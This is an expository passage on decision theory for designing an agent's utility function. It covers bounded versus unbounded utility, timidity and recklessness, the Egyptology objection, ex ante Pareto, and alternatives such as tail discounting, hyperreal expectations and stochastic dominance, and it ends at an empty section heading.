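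None of these arguments is decisive, so calculating the agent's choice under several rules is useful. In the case with 100 options, a unit in morality 1 is worth anywhere from half as much as a unit in morality 2 (under max-mean) to 50 times as much (under MADAM). With a credence of 70% in morality 1, the agent chooses A under all six rules. With a credence of 30%, it chooses A under four of them but not under zero-one or max-mean, so the designer has to decide what equal influence should mean.

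## Testing the bounded function for choices its owner would reject

Once a designer has set a bounded function's limits, curve and scale, the function also determines choices in cases the designer never considered. Philosophers have collected cases in which bounded functions lead to choices most people would reject, and a designer can use these cases to find the numbers at which a particular function does so. For example, suppose an agent uses the slow curve, n/(n + K), with K set to ten billion.

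### The devil's trades

Beckstead and Thomas imagine that God gives a dying person a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten happy years with probability 0.999 and otherwise nothing. Next he offers 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each trade multiplies the years by 10 and the probability by 0.999, so the expected number of years rises almost tenfold. After an hour and 50,000 trades, the person holds a ticket for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years that works with a probability of less than 1 in 10²¹, and dies that night.

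Every trade looks like an improvement, but hardly anybody would exchange the first ticket for the last. An agent that maximises expected years makes all the trades. The agent with the slow curve stops after thirteen, with a 98.7% chance of ten trillion years, which seems sensible, but it then refuses much better offers too. Ten trillion years have a utility of 0.999001, and the maximum is 1. If a new ticket is 0.1% less likely to work, even the maximum utility counts for only 0.999 in comparison, so the agent would turn the ticket down however many years it offered.

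Beckstead and Thomas call a theory timid if it makes such refusals no matter how strictly we define a "slight" fall in probability. That is, for any definition of "slight", there is some payoff x and some slight fall from p to q such that x with probability p is no worse than any payoff, however large, with probability q. They prove that every theory is timid, reckless or non-transitive.

If a theory is not timid, then for some definition of "slight", a large enough increase in payoff always makes up for a slight fall in probability. We can start with any payoff for certain, lower its probability slightly, raise the payoff until the result is better, and repeat. If each step lowers the probability by 0.1% of its current value, about 13,800 steps bring it down to one in a million. If "better than" is transitive, the theory must then prefer a one-in-a-million chance of some finite payoff to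 the original payoff for certain. The same reasoning works for any starting payoff and any probability above zero, so the theory is reckless.

The steps may differ in size, but they cannot shrink so fast that the probability never falls below a threshold such as one in ten. Beckstead and Thomas rule this out by assuming that every probability has a range of others around it that count as close to it. Once the probability is near one in ten, a single step reaches it and the next goes below.

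Someone who gives up transitivity can accept every trade and still prefer the first ticket to the last. But they would then pay to swap the last ticket for the first, and the devil could offer the same series of trades again.

### Timidity is an upper bound

An agent that maximises expected utility is timid if and only if its utility function has an upper bound. Let the outcome "nothing" have a utility of 0, and let M be the least upper bound on the utility of the payoffs. For any probability q below 1, however close to 1, some payoff x has a utility of at least qM, because utilities come as close to M as one likes. A payoff with probability q has an expected utility of at most qM, so x for certain is at least as good as any such gamble, and the agent is timid.

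If utility has no upper limit, then for any payoff x and any probabilities p and q above zero, some payoff y has a utility greater than p × u(x)/q. Getting y with probability q is then worth more than getting x with probability p, so the agent is never timid.

A designer who bounds the function can therefore choose only where timidity begins. With a K of ten billion lives, saving a trillion for certain has a utility of 0.9901. A 99% chance of saving any number of lives has an expected utility below 0.99, so the agent would save the trillion for certain rather than take a 99% chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰.

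In *Summary*, a plain-language account of the paradox, Francis finds timidity much harder to accept in this version than in the original. A dying person might reasonably be content with a very long life, but when each of the devil's tickets saves ten times as many other people as the last, taking one more seems clearly right, no matter how many one already has.

A lower bound makes an agent risk-seeking about bad outcomes, which is the counterpart of timidity about good ones. With the symmetrical curve, an agent prefers a 99% chance of 10¹⁰⁰ miserable lives to a trillion such lives for certain. Beckstead and Thomas think their objections count most heavily against timidity about bad outcomes.

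### Small losses that outweigh any gain

Kosonen describes a further test with two prospects that depend on a fair coin, so neither outcome is improbable. In prospect A, heads brings many happy lives and tails gives one person a headache. In prospect B, heads brings far more happy lives and tails gives two people headaches. If A's happy lives already have a utility close to the bound, the extra lives in B add less utility than the extra headache subtracts, so the agent chooses A. In a similar case from Beckstead and Thomas, one additional second of misery on tails outweighs an increase from 10¹⁰ to 10⁸⁰ happy years on heads.

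Suppose a headache is as bad as losing a millionth of a happy life. For each loss, the table lists how many lives the smaller prospect must contain before no larger number of lives can make up for that loss.

| Loss | Slow curve | Fast curve | Clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 1% risk of losing everything | 10¹² | 5 × 10¹⁰ | 10¹⁰ |
| A one-in-a-million risk of losing everything | 10¹⁶ | 1.4 × 10¹¹ | 10¹⁰ |
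| An equally likely extra headache | 10²⁶ | 3.7 × 10¹¹ | 10¹⁰ |

With the slow curve, the headache matters only at numbers far beyond any population that has ever existed, but with the fast curve it matters at 370 billion lives, which a civilisation on a few planets could reach over time. A designer who finds the headache verdict intolerable therefore has a strong reason to avoid the fast curve or make K much larger.

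Beckstead and Thomas describe a sequence of changes in which each loss is both small and unlikely, because someone might object that the 1% risk to a trillion lives in the first row is a serious matter. The sequence begins with a raffle that has a 0.1 chance of saving 1,000 lives. The first change lets a winning ticket save 10,000 lives, but in one win out of a hundred a fault limits the number to 999, so the raffle now has a 0.099 chance of saving 10,000 lives and a 0.001 chance of saving 999. Each later change multiplies the larger number by ten and subtracts one from the smaller. After 1,000 changes, the raffle has a 0.099 chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³ lives and otherwise saves nobody.

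Each change seems well worth making, and if each one is, then by transitivity the last prospect is better than the first. But a timid theory must sometimes rank the first prospect at least as high as the last, and it then implies that at least one of the changes is not worth making.

For the agent with the slow curve, 1,000 lives are too few for this to happen. Suppose instead that the sequence starts with a 0.1 chance of saving a trillion lives, and each change takes a billion from the smaller number. The agent accepts five changes and rejects the sixth, which would raise the larger number from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ and lower the smaller one from 995 billion to 994 billion. The gain is far larger than the loss and 99 times as likely, but it adds only 8.9 × 10⁻⁹ to expected utility, while the loss subtracts 9.9 × 10⁻⁹.

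These verdicts are correct if value levels off, because the additional lives are then worth almost nothing. The idea has defenders for at least some goods. Bernard Williams gave the classic statement of the view that additional years of happy life have limited value for the person who lives them. Nojoumian's *Partial aggregation for prioritarians* defends theories that put an upper bound on the moral significance of benefits, so that benefits add up in some cases but not all. But the agent needs a limit on the total, and a limit on how much each benefit counts does not by itself limit the sum over an unlimited number of people. Beckstead and Thomas point out that utilitarianism and many of its rivals put no bound on the total value of lives. Giving priority to the badly off, or counting equality as a further good, does not automatically create one.

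If the curve instead represents caution about risk, the headache case is harder to defend. A coin toss is an ordinary risk, and few people are so cautious that they would let an extra second of misery on tails outweigh seventy orders of magnitude on heads.

A better defence is that people judge large numbers badly. Russell and Isaacs used this point to argue for unbounded utilities, but it supports timidity equally well. The defence weakens as the numbers get smaller, so a function that fails at a few hundred billion lives is harder to defend than one that fails at 10²⁶.

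### Lives that the choice cannot affect

An agent that applies a bounded utility function to all the good in the world has to know how much good already exists. Suppose someone in an unreachable galaxy attempts a rescue with a 50% chance of saving a trillion lives. The agent can choose option B, a 0.6% chance of saving a trillion lives, or option C, a 50% chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰ lives. Option C succeeds exactly when the distant rescue does, and option B succeeds only when the distant rescue fails.

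| Lives saved in total | Probability 50% | Probability 0.6% | Probability 49.4% | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B, with the distant rescue | 10¹² | 10¹² | 0 | 0.501 |
| C, with the distant rescue | 10¹⁰⁰ + 10¹² | 0 | 0 | 0.500 |
| B, without it | 0 | 10¹² | 0 | 0.006 |
| C, without it | 10¹⁰⁰ | 0 | 0 | 0.500 |

If nobody attempts the distant rescue, the agent chooses C, as almost anyone would. If somebody does, it chooses B, although C still saves far more people and has 83 times the probability. Beckstead and Thomas, who devised this kind of case, show that a timid theory must sometimes choose B even when C's probability is a trillion times B's. The agent with the slow curve does so when the smaller rescues each involve more than about 10²² lives.

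The agent's choices can also depend on the past. Jefferson McMahan and Derek Parfit raised a similar objection to the view that the best population is the one with the highest average welfare. They argued that it would be strange if a choice made now depended on how well the ancient Egyptians lived. This became known as the Egyptology objection, and it applies to many bounded functions. The agent preferred saving a trillion lives for certain to a 99% chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰, but it switches to the gamble if it learns that 200 million people lived happily in ancient times.

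This happens because b good lives that exist whatever the agent does affect its choices in the same way as raising K to K + b. The 200 million past lives effectively raise K slightly, which lowers the utility of the sure trillion from 0.9901 to 0.9899, just below that of the gamble. This case is mild because the two options were almost tied. A designer who knows b can correct for it by counting only the lives that the agent could affect.

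The fast curve doesn't have this problem as long as it counts only good lives. A known number of past lives shrinks all its differences in utility by the same factor, which doesn't change how it ranks the options. But this doesn't help when a payoff depends on what the past was like.

Beckstead and Thomas describe a utopia whose historians have good records of an equally happy past, but can't quite rule out that an earlier generation falsified them to hide something terrible. The choice is between a policy that would benefit everyone alive if the records are true and one that would benefit only a few people, and only if the records are false. A bounded function may favour the second policy, because if the past was good, the world is already close to the bound and further benefits add little utility.

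Suppose the past contained a trillion happy lives with probability 99% and none with probability 1%. The agent can choose either an option that adds a billion happy lives if the past was good or one that adds ten million if it was not. With the slow curve, the first option adds 9.7 × 10⁻⁶ to expected utility and the second adds 10.0 × 10⁻⁶, so the agent prefers a 1% chance of the much smaller benefit to a 99% chance of the larger one. With the fast curve, even a 1% chance of adding a single life would beat a 99% chance of adding the billion. Beckstead and Thomas find this ironic, since a main attraction of bounds was that they discourage long shots.

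An argument that Kosonen sets out shows that a better curve would not avoid these problems. Suppose the agent can create one happy life for certain, or take a 1% chance of creating 101. A distant planet will have no happy lives if the gamble would succeed. Otherwise it will have between 1 and 100, and each number has a probability of 0.99%.

| | Probability 1% | Probability 0.99% each |
|---|---|---|
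| Distant planet | 0 | 1, 2, …, 100 |
| Total with the sure life | 1 | 2, 3, …, 101 |
| Total with the gamble | 101 | 1, 2, …, 100 |

The two totals have the same probabilities, except that the gamble moves a 0.01% chance from a total of 1 to a total of 101. Anyone who thinks more happy lives are better must therefore prefer the gamble, however sharply their curve flattens. But without the distant planet, an agent with a K of 10 lives values the sure life ten times as highly as the gamble. With smaller probabilities and larger numbers, one can construct such a planet for any long shot. So an agent that cares only about the total number of lives, and refuses some long shots however large the prize, must let lives it cannot affect influence some of its choices.

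Russell (2021) describes a way to avoid this problem in *On two arguments for Fanaticism*, for agents that care about more than the total. The designer gives nearby and distant lives separate bounded functions and adds the two results. Whatever happens far away then adds the same amount to every option, so it doesn't affect the comparison. In the rescue case, the agent chooses C whether or not anybody attempts the distant rescue.

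The drawback is that value depends on where people live. With a slow curve for each of two galaxies, ten billion people in one galaxy are worth 0.5, while five billion in each are worth 0.67 in total, although nobody is better off. Once a galaxy's value is near its maximum, adding people there cannot make up for a large loss elsewhere. If the number of galaxies has no limit, the total is bounded only if the designer gives most of them very little weight.

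Russell also doubts the seemingly obvious principle behind the objection, that what happens far away is irrelevant if it is the same under both options. He proves that if only the number of lives matters, this principle cannot hold for every prospect without contradicting the idea that a prospect with better chances is better. The contradiction requires St Petersburg gambles. Beckstead and Thomas object only to dramatic violations of the principle, and perhaps it still holds in ordinary cases. Russell answers that once people know it fails in some cases, they should trust their intuitions about it less in all cases. Wilkinson (2023) disagrees, arguing in *Egyptology and Fanaticism* that the premises of the Egyptology argument survive this criticism. On either view, a designer can limit the practical damage by checking whether plausible discoveries about the past or distant places would reverse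 the agent's choices.

### Harsanyi's theorem

The tests so far treat lives as units of good, while others concern what the people themselves have reason to want. Ex ante Pareto is the principle that a prospect is better overall if it is better for someone and worse for no one, judged by each person's own prospects. Harsanyi's theorem, mentioned earlier in connection with moral uncertainty, describes what this principle requires of an agent that acts for a fixed group of people.

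The theorem has three premises. First, the ranking of prospects by how good they are for each person satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, so each person has a utility function. Second, the overall ranking of prospects also satisfies these axioms. Third, the overall ranking respects ex ante Pareto, including the condition that prospects equally good for everyone are equally good overall. Together, these premises imply that overall utility is a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities, or their unweighted sum if everyone has equal weight.

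A case with two people illustrates why. Suppose that Alice and Bob can each have a utility of 0 or 1. In one prospect, both get 1 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. In another, Alice gets 1 on heads and Bob gets 1 on tails. Each person has an even chance of 1 in both prospects, so the prospects must be equally good overall. Write W(a, b) for the overall utility when Alice gets a and Bob gets b, and set W(0, 0) to 0. Then

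½W(1, 1) = ½W(1, 0) + ½W(0, 1).

Multiplying by 2 shows that giving Alice and Bob 1 each is worth exactly as much as giving 1 to Alice alone plus giving 1 to Bob alone. With a curve that levels off, giving them 1 each is worth less than that sum.

Rejecting expected utility theory for the overall ranking would probably not help. Cibinel states that, under weak assumptions, ex ante Pareto and statewise dominance already imply a sum of individual utilities. Statewise dominance is the principle that a prospect is better if it is sure to turn out better.

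### What a bounded total does to people

Kosonen examines agents that add up everyone's welfare in each possible state of the world, apply a bounded function to the total, and then average the results over the states. She proves that such agents violate ex ante Pareto.

For a simple example, let K people each have a welfare of 1 for certain, or let a single coin toss give all of them 2.1 or all of them 0. The expected welfare of each person is 1 with the sure option and 1.05 with the gamble. If people should maximise their expected welfare, the gamble is better for every one of them. But the total is K with the sure option, which has a utility of K/(K + K) = 0.50. With the gamble it is 2.1K or 0, which has an expected utility of

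½ × 2.1K/(2.1K + K) ≈ 0.34.

The agent chooses the sure option. A larger prize would not change this, because an even chance of any finite total is worth less than 0.5. The agent would turn down the gamble on everyone's behalf even if heads gave them a million times as much welfare.

If nobody else existed, the agent would accept the original gamble for any group of fewer than K/21 people, which is about 476 million when K is ten billion. An agent deciding for a small group in an otherwise empty world will seldom violate the principle by much.

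One could defend the bounded function by arguing that people need not maximise their expected welfare. Perhaps the gamble isn't better for them, because it is reasonable to be cautious about one's own welfare, and the curve reflects this caution. Kosonen replies that the violation recurs even if each person is as cautious as the curve implies, because the agent's caution, unlike a person's own, depends on everybody's welfare.

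Suppose K is 10 units of welfare, and Alice can either have 10 units for certain or take a coin toss that gives her 30 or 5. Her own attitude to risk matches the curve. Whatever she chooses, many other people have 100 units in total if the coin lands heads and none if it lands tails.

| | Total on heads | Total on tails | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice alone, sure option | 10 | 10 | 0.50 |
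| Alice alone, gamble | 30 | 5 | 0.54 |
| With the others, sure option | 110 | 10 | 0.71 |
| With the others, gamble | 130 | 5 | 0.63 |

Judged on its own, the gamble is better for Alice and makes no difference to anybody else. The agent still prefers the sure option when the others exist, because on heads their happiness brings the total near the bound, where Alice's extra 20 units hardly count, while on tails her loss of 5 counts in full.

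No other attitude to risk would solve the problem. Consider a coin toss that raises or lowers Alice's welfare by d, and write f for the curve and t for the total if she doesn't toss. Suppose first that tossing is at least as good for her as not tossing. By ex ante Pareto, it must then be at least as good overall whatever the other people's welfare, so for every t

f(t + d) − f(t) ≥ f(t) − f(t − d).

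Each further step of d must therefore add at least as much utility as the one before, and enough steps would take f past any upper bound. If not tossing is at least as good for her, the inequality is reversed. Each step of d downwards must then subtract at least as much utility as the one before, and enough steps would take f past any lower bound. A function bounded above and below must therefore violate ex ante Pareto in one of these ways.

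### Ways to avoid the conflict

The argument requires totals that are unbounded both above and below. If an agent acts for a fixed group, the designer can give each member a utility function with values in [0,1] and divide the sum by the size of the group. The result is bounded but still a weighted sum, so it satisfies Harsanyi's theorem. This would suit an assistant that serves a team of fifty people.

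When the agent's choices affect how many people exist, the designer could look for the largest physically possible population and make the utility function a straight line up to that point. Kosonen objects that no one can be certain such a limit exists, and any credence in a larger or infinite universe means the function must curve again. Kosonen also objects that even if the limit exists, it is probably so high that the bound would give little protection against Pascal's mugger.

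If each person's welfare is bounded, average welfare is bounded too, however many people there are. But McMahan and Parfit attacked the average view with the Egyptology objection. The view can also imply that adding people with bad lives is better than adding a larger number of people with good lives, if the larger group would lower the average more.

The agent could instead average first and apply the curve to the expected total. In the example with K people, it would then choose the gamble, because an expected total of 1.05K is more than K. But applying the curve after averaging doesn't change which option the agent prefers, so this agent is as reckless as one with no bound. Prioritarians, who hold that benefits matter more for people who are worse off, face a similar choice about when to apply their curve. Applying it to final outcomes can violate ex ante Pareto, and Gustafsson argues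 in *Ex-Ante Prioritarianism Violates Sequential Ex-Ante Pareto* that applying it to each person's expectation violates a version of that principle for sequences of choices.

### Doubts about ex ante Pareto

The designer can also question the principle. In *The ex ante pareto principle*, Mahtani (2017) argues that it is ill defined, because a person's prospects can depend on how one picks out the person. Suppose that either Ann or Bob is ill, with equal probability, and that a treatment given to both would raise the ill person's welfare by 3 and lower the healthy person's by 2. Ann and Bob each have an expected gain of 0.5, so the treatment is better for everyone. But if we describe the same two people as "the ill person" and "the healthy person", the first is certain to gain 3 and the second is certain to lose 2, so the treatment is not better for everyone. In *Frege's puzzle and the ex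 ante Pareto principle*, Mahtani adds that almost every choice between policies allows rival descriptions of this kind.

This is a serious problem for the principle in general, but it doesn't excuse the agent in the example with K people. However the coin lands, all K people are equally well off, so each faces the same gamble under any description.

Hong and Russell (2024), in *Paradoxes of Infinite Aggregation*, attack the principle more directly. Their example has two infinite teams, each divided into cohorts. The first cohort has 2 people, the second 16, the third 512, and the nth 2 to the power n². In both games, somebody tosses a coin until it lands heads. In the first game, a separate toss picks a team, and if the first head comes on toss n, everyone in that team's nth cohort gets a cake. In the second game, a head on the first toss wins nothing, and if the first head comes on toss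 n + 1, everyone in the nth cohort of both teams gets a cake.

| First head on toss | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cakes if one team wins | 2 | 16 | 512 | 65,536 |
| Cakes if both teams can win | 0 | 4 | 32 | 1,024 |

A person in the nth cohort has a 1 in 2ⁿ⁺¹ chance of getting a cake in either game, so ex ante Pareto implies that the games are equally good. But the first game is certain to give out more cakes. Anyone who thinks this makes the first game better has to give up ex ante Pareto as a universal principle. Hong and Russell prove that ex ante Pareto conflicts with statewise dominance under much weaker assumptions than all cakes counting equally, and that the conflict also arises for many theories that reject expected utility.

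A bounded function of the number of cakes ranks the first game higher, and its violation of ex ante Pareto seems reasonable here. But the case requires infinitely many people, each with their own chance of a cake, so it gives little reason to overrule ten billion people who would all be better off with the same coin toss.

Kosonen argues that agents that ignore very small probabilities also violate ex ante Pareto, so the principle doesn't favor every alternative over a bounded function. An agent that maximizes an unbounded sum of welfare can satisfy the principle when the number of people is finite, but that agent is reckless and would make all 50,000 of the devil's trades.

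## Options for someone who will not accept a bound

A designer who rejects both a bound and the devil's trades can leave utility unbounded and instead restrict the agent's probabilities, have it ignore very unlikely outcomes, use a richer system of numbers, or compare options without averaging. Each approach works up to a point but has drawbacks.

### Admitting only finite expectations

The smallest change is to keep expected utility but allow only probability distributions under which the utility function has a finite expectation. An example is the planet-counting agent from the discussion of *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3*, which gives n planets a probability of 2⁻ⁿ and so expects 2 planets.

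An agent that starts with such probabilities doesn't lose them through ordinary reasoning. Suppose it mixes two prospects P and Q, with probability p for P. The expected absolute utility of the mixture is

p × E_P|u| + (1 − p) × E_Q|u|,

which is finite if both parts are. Suppose instead that the agent learns that an event of probability q has happened. Outcomes outside the event drop out, and the agent divides the other probabilities by q, so the expected absolute utility is at most 1/q times what it was. For example, learning that there are more than ten planets, which had a probability of 2⁻¹⁰, could raise an expectation of 2 to at most 2,048. In fact it raises it to 12.

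An infinite mixture of integrable lotteries may not be integrable. A certainty of 2ᵏ planets is integrable for every k, but mixing these certainties with probabilities 2⁻ᵏ gives the St Petersburg game. The agent therefore has to exclude some infinite mixtures, which is how it avoids Christiano's contradictions. The designer must also fit the probabilities to the utility function. If the probability of n planets is 2⁻ⁿ for n = 1, 2, 3, and so on, expected utility is 6 when n planets are worth n², but infinite when they are worth 2ⁿ.

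A commenter in the same discussion objected that this requires a very strange prior that penalises large worlds. If the probability of n planets is 2⁻ⁿ, the chance of 1,000 or more is about 2 × 10⁻³⁰¹. If a telescope that errs once in a trillion observations reported 1,000 planets, the agent would conclude that the telescope was wrong.

A milder penalty is enough, however. If the probability of n planets is proportional to 1/n³, the expected number is about 1.4, and the chance of 1,000 or more is about 4 in 10 million, which good evidence can overcome. Pascal's mugger still fails, because promising ten times as many planets makes the promise a thousand times less likely. The objection remains strong for numbers that are huge but easy to describe. A world with 10¹⁰⁰ planets would have a prior probability of about 10⁻³⁰⁰, although a short program could generate it. De Blanc's theorems imply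 that an agent whose prior gives more weight to short programs cannot be protected from the mugger in this way.

*Utility need not be bounded* proposes axioms that allow unbounded utilities. They also admit acts of infinite utility but give them a lesser status, much as measure theory admits functions whose integrals are infinite. Every agent that satisfies Savage's axioms also satisfies these, with the same probabilities and utilities.

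### Ignoring small probabilities

Kosonen's *Tiny probabilities of great value* describes a simple version of this approach. The agent picks a threshold, assumes that no outcome with a smaller probability will happen, and maximises expected utility on that assumption. If Pascal sets the threshold at one in a million, he gives Bostrom's mugger nothing, because he puts the probability that the mugger will keep his promise at 10⁻¹⁶.

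If an agent ignores outcomes below a probability threshold, its evaluation depends on how finely it divides the outcomes. Suppose a rescue will save between 1,000,001 and 2,000,000 people, with every number equally likely. Each exact number has a probability of one in a million, so an agent with a threshold of one in 100,000 ignores all of them and has nothing left to average. If it rounds the numbers to the nearest thousand, most have a probability of one in a thousand, and the agent counts them all.

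Tail discounting, one of several versions that Kosonen examines, avoids this. The agent ranks the outcomes from worst to best, removes the threshold probability from each end, and averages the rest. In the rescue it removes ten numbers from each end, which leaves the average unchanged. In the St Petersburg game, with a threshold of 2⁻²⁰ (about one in a million), it removes every prize above 2²⁰ and the same probability from the lowest prize, so the game is worth about 20.

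This agent is timid at the threshold, because no prize can make up for a fall in probability from just above the threshold to the threshold itself. Above the threshold it has no protection, so a mugger who can raise its credence to two in a million can succeed by promising enough.

Tail discounting also violates independence. Suppose the threshold is one in 1,000 and an agent must choose between 1 unit of utility for certain (A) and a 1% chance of 1,000 units (B). In the second column, the agent has only a one in ten chance of receiving the prospect.

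| | Value on its own | Value of one chance in ten |
|---|---|---|
| A, 1 unit for certain | 1 | 0.099 |
| B, a 1% chance of 1,000 units | 9.02 | 0 |

On its own, B is better than A. But a one-in-ten chance of B is a 0.1% chance of 1,000 units, which the agent ignores, so it prefers a one-in-ten chance of A.

Suppose the agent has a one-in-ten chance of getting A, and knows that if it wins, someone will offer to exchange A for B. It can foresee that it would accept, which would leave it with a prospect it now values at 0. If it can give up 0.01 units to prevent the offer, it will. This is a sure loss, because it could have kept both its chance of A and the 0.01 units by declining the offer.

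Kosonen calls this way of exploiting such agents the Independence Money Pump and considers it a difficult challenge for anyone who discounts small probabilities. In one way it is worse than Lin's problem with her St Petersburg ticket, because it needs only ordinary prizes that a casino could pay. An agent would avoid being exploited if it could bind itself to decline the offer, and the same is true of Lin.

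Ignoring small probabilities creates a further problem when many agents do it. If ten million copies of an agent each ignore an independent one-in-ten-million chance of causing a disaster, the chance that at least one of them causes it is 63%.

A related proposal uses the agent's knowledge instead of a threshold. The agent supposes that everything it knows is true, then maximises expected utility. If it knows that the mugger is lying, it gives his promise no weight. But a designer would need a test for when an agent knows something, and choosing that test may be no easier than choosing a threshold.

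### Giving infinite expectations different sizes

Two St Petersburg games are hard to compare partly because ordinary mathematics gives both the same expectation, positive infinity. *Evaluating the Infinite* (Ord 2025) uses the hyperreal numbers, which include many infinite values. Each hyperreal can be written as an infinite sequence of ordinary numbers. The sequence 5, 5, 5, … represents 5, and 1, 2, 3, … represents an infinite number called ω. Arithmetic works position by position, so 2, 4, 6, … represents 2ω. Two sequences that agree from some point on represent the same number.

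Ord takes the value of an infinite sum to be the number that its sequence of running totals represents. For the St Petersburg game, he multiplies each possible utility by its probability, in order.

| Utility | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Running total | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

The running total at n is log₂ n rounded down, so the game is worth L, the infinite number log₂ ω rounded down. A 50% chance of the game halves every running total, so it is worth L/2. A 99% chance of the game is now better than a 1% chance.

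The order of addition still matters, as it did for Nover and Hájek's cards. Adding toss by toss gives running totals of 1, 2, 3, …, and so a value of ω, which is far larger than L. Adding in order of utility causes a problem with the Petrograd game, which always pays one unit more than the St Petersburg game. Counting payoffs up to 8, the Petrograd game's total is 2.75 and the St Petersburg game's is 3. Counting payoffs up to 9, the Petrograd game's total rises to 3.875 and the other stays at 3. The same reversal happens at every power of two. Comparing the games with hyperreals therefore requires a rule, called an ultrafilter, for which positions count when two sequences keep overtaking each other. Nobody can specify an ultrafilter in full, so Ord treats claims that depend on it as indeterminate.

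Continuity also fails. Someone who receives one unit of utility every year forever gets 1 + 1 + 1 + …, which is ω. Since log₂ n eventually falls below any fixed fraction of n, L is smaller than any ordinary fraction of ω, even a millionth. So any ordinary chance of the endless life, however small, is better than playing a St Petersburg game for certain. Ord suggests either giving up continuity or allowing infinitesimal probabilities in the mixtures.

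This approach does not reduce recklessness, because any ordinary chance of playing the game is still worth more than any finite sum. Ord acknowledges this, and his best guess is that the remedy is a limit on how much morality demands, so that taking the long shot may be better without being required.

### Deriving values from symmetry

Ord also hopes for a version in which doubling every prize doubles a game's value. Goodsell (2025), in *Symmetries of Value*, points out an obstacle. The St Petersburg game is itself an even chance of 2 and of a game with every prize doubled. If the doubled game were worth 2L, the original would be worth

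½ × 2 + ½ × 2L = L + 1,

which is not L. So if value depends only on the probabilities of the outcomes, and an even chance of two prospects is worth their average, doubling the prizes cannot double the value.

Goodsell's theory starts from rankings instead of infinite numbers. It keeps a complete and transitive ranking, independence, and expected utility for prospects with finitely many outcomes. It drops continuity and adds stochastic dominance, which says that moving probability from worse outcomes to better ones improves a prospect. Goodsell used this framework earlier, in *Decision theory unbound* (2024), to argue that unbounded utility in ethics is compatible with a desirable decision theory.

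The newer paper adds two symmetry principles. Stretching or shifting the utilities in two prospects by the same amount leaves their ranking alone, and reversing the signs of all the utilities reverses it. Consider a version of the St Petersburg game that pays −2, 4, −8, 16 and so on. Its contributions are −1 + 1 − 1 + …, so it has no expected utility. But it is an even chance of −2 and of the same game with every prize multiplied by −2. If the game were better than a sure −½, the multiplied game would be worse than 1, and the mixture would be worse than

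½ × (−2) + ½ × 1 = −½.

The game would then be both better and worse than −½. Assuming it is worse leads to the same contradiction, so it must be exactly as good as −½.

Goodsell adds a continuity assumption for prospects whose expected difference shrinks to zero, and derives a value of ln 2 (about 0.69) for the Pasadena game. The standard axioms had allowed any finite value. The theory also ranks the Petrograd game above the St Petersburg game, as it should. Goodsell proves that all these principles are consistent, so the theory handles the difficult games more satisfactorily than Ord's does. Goodsell's theory still ranks the St Petersburg game above every possible outcome, so the agent remains reckless. Goodsell also notes a result by Luc Lauwers that such a complete ranking cannot be constructed explicitly, which is a serious limitation for anyone who has to program one.

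### Putting one outcome below all others

Some people reject a bound because they think one kind of outcome matters incomparably more than everything else. Maggie, who put any chance of the aquarium ahead of the park, had such preferences. In 1954 Melvin Hausner showed that a list of utilities, in which later ones only break ties, can describe the preferences of any agent that satisfies all the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms except continuity. Such utilities are called lexicographic, after the way dictionaries order words.

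Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, derive a list of exactly two utilities for agents with one infinitely bad outcome. Their main axiom says that a prospect with any chance of this outcome, however small, is worse than every prospect with no chance of it. Continuity still holds among safe prospects. If v is an ordinary utility function for safe outcomes, the agent's utilities are then

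- (0, v) for a safe outcome
- (−1, 0) for the infinitely bad one.

The expected value of the first number is minus the probability of disaster, so the agent minimises that probability and considers ordinary utility only when two options are equally safe.

Shakerinava and colleagues prove that, with suitable discounting, an agent in a finite environment has a policy that never randomises and is best from every starting state. The more common method of maximising reward subject to a limit on risk lacks this guarantee and may require the agent to choose at random. They acknowledge that objectives that permit no trade-off may be uncommon in practice.

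The drawback is serious wherever risks can't be exactly equal. If one plan gains 1,000 units with a disaster risk of one in a million, and another gains nothing with a risk of 0.999 in a million, the agent chooses the second. If nearly every action changes the risk slightly, ordinary utility hardly ever affects what the agent does. A mugger can threaten the infinitely bad outcome without naming a large number, because the agent will give up any amount of ordinary goods to reduce that outcome's probability at all. And if v has no limit, the second utility can still have an infinite or undefined expectation.

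### Ranking only by stochastic dominance

An agent can also do without a rule that ranks every pair of prospects. One prospect stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach every level of goodness and more likely to reach some level. For example, an even chance of saving one life or three dominates an even chance of saving one life or two. Christian Tarsney has proposed that rationality requires only that an agent respect stochastic dominance.

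Without uncertainty about the rest of the world, this permits most choices. For example, neither saving one life for certain nor a 0.1% chance of saving 2,000 dominates the other, because the first is more likely to save at least one person and the second is more likely to save at least two. But an agent that cares about all the good in the world is also uncertain about how much good there is apart from what its choice affects. Tarsney proved that with enough independent uncertainty of this kind, an option with a higher expected value can dominate one with a lower expected value, even if it would not do so without that uncertainty.

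To see how, suppose the background value follows a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak and tails that shrink exponentially. If its scale is b lives, then well below the peak, saving one life reduces the chance of falling short of any given total by a fraction of about 1/b. A probability ε of saving V lives reduces that chance by a fraction

ε × (1 − e^(−V/b)).

If the gamble's fraction is at least as large as the sure life's, which is 1/b, the gamble does better at every low total. Its advantage is greater at higher totals, so it dominates. With b = 2,000, the gamble's fraction is 0.00063 and the sure life's is 0.0005, so the agent must gamble. With b = 1,000, the fractions are 0.00086 and 0.001, so the agent may choose either.

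The gamble's fraction can never exceed ε, however many lives are at stake. With a scale of a million lives, the agent may therefore save one life for certain instead of taking any chance below one in a million. The view's main attraction is that it requires agents to maximise expected value in many ordinary cases but often lets them refuse extreme long shots. This protection weakens as the background uncertainty grows. With a scale of 10²⁰ lives, a probability of 10⁻¹⁹ can be enough to require the gamble. A designer also needs another rule for the many choices that stochastic dominance leaves open.

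### Wilkinson's argument for recklessness

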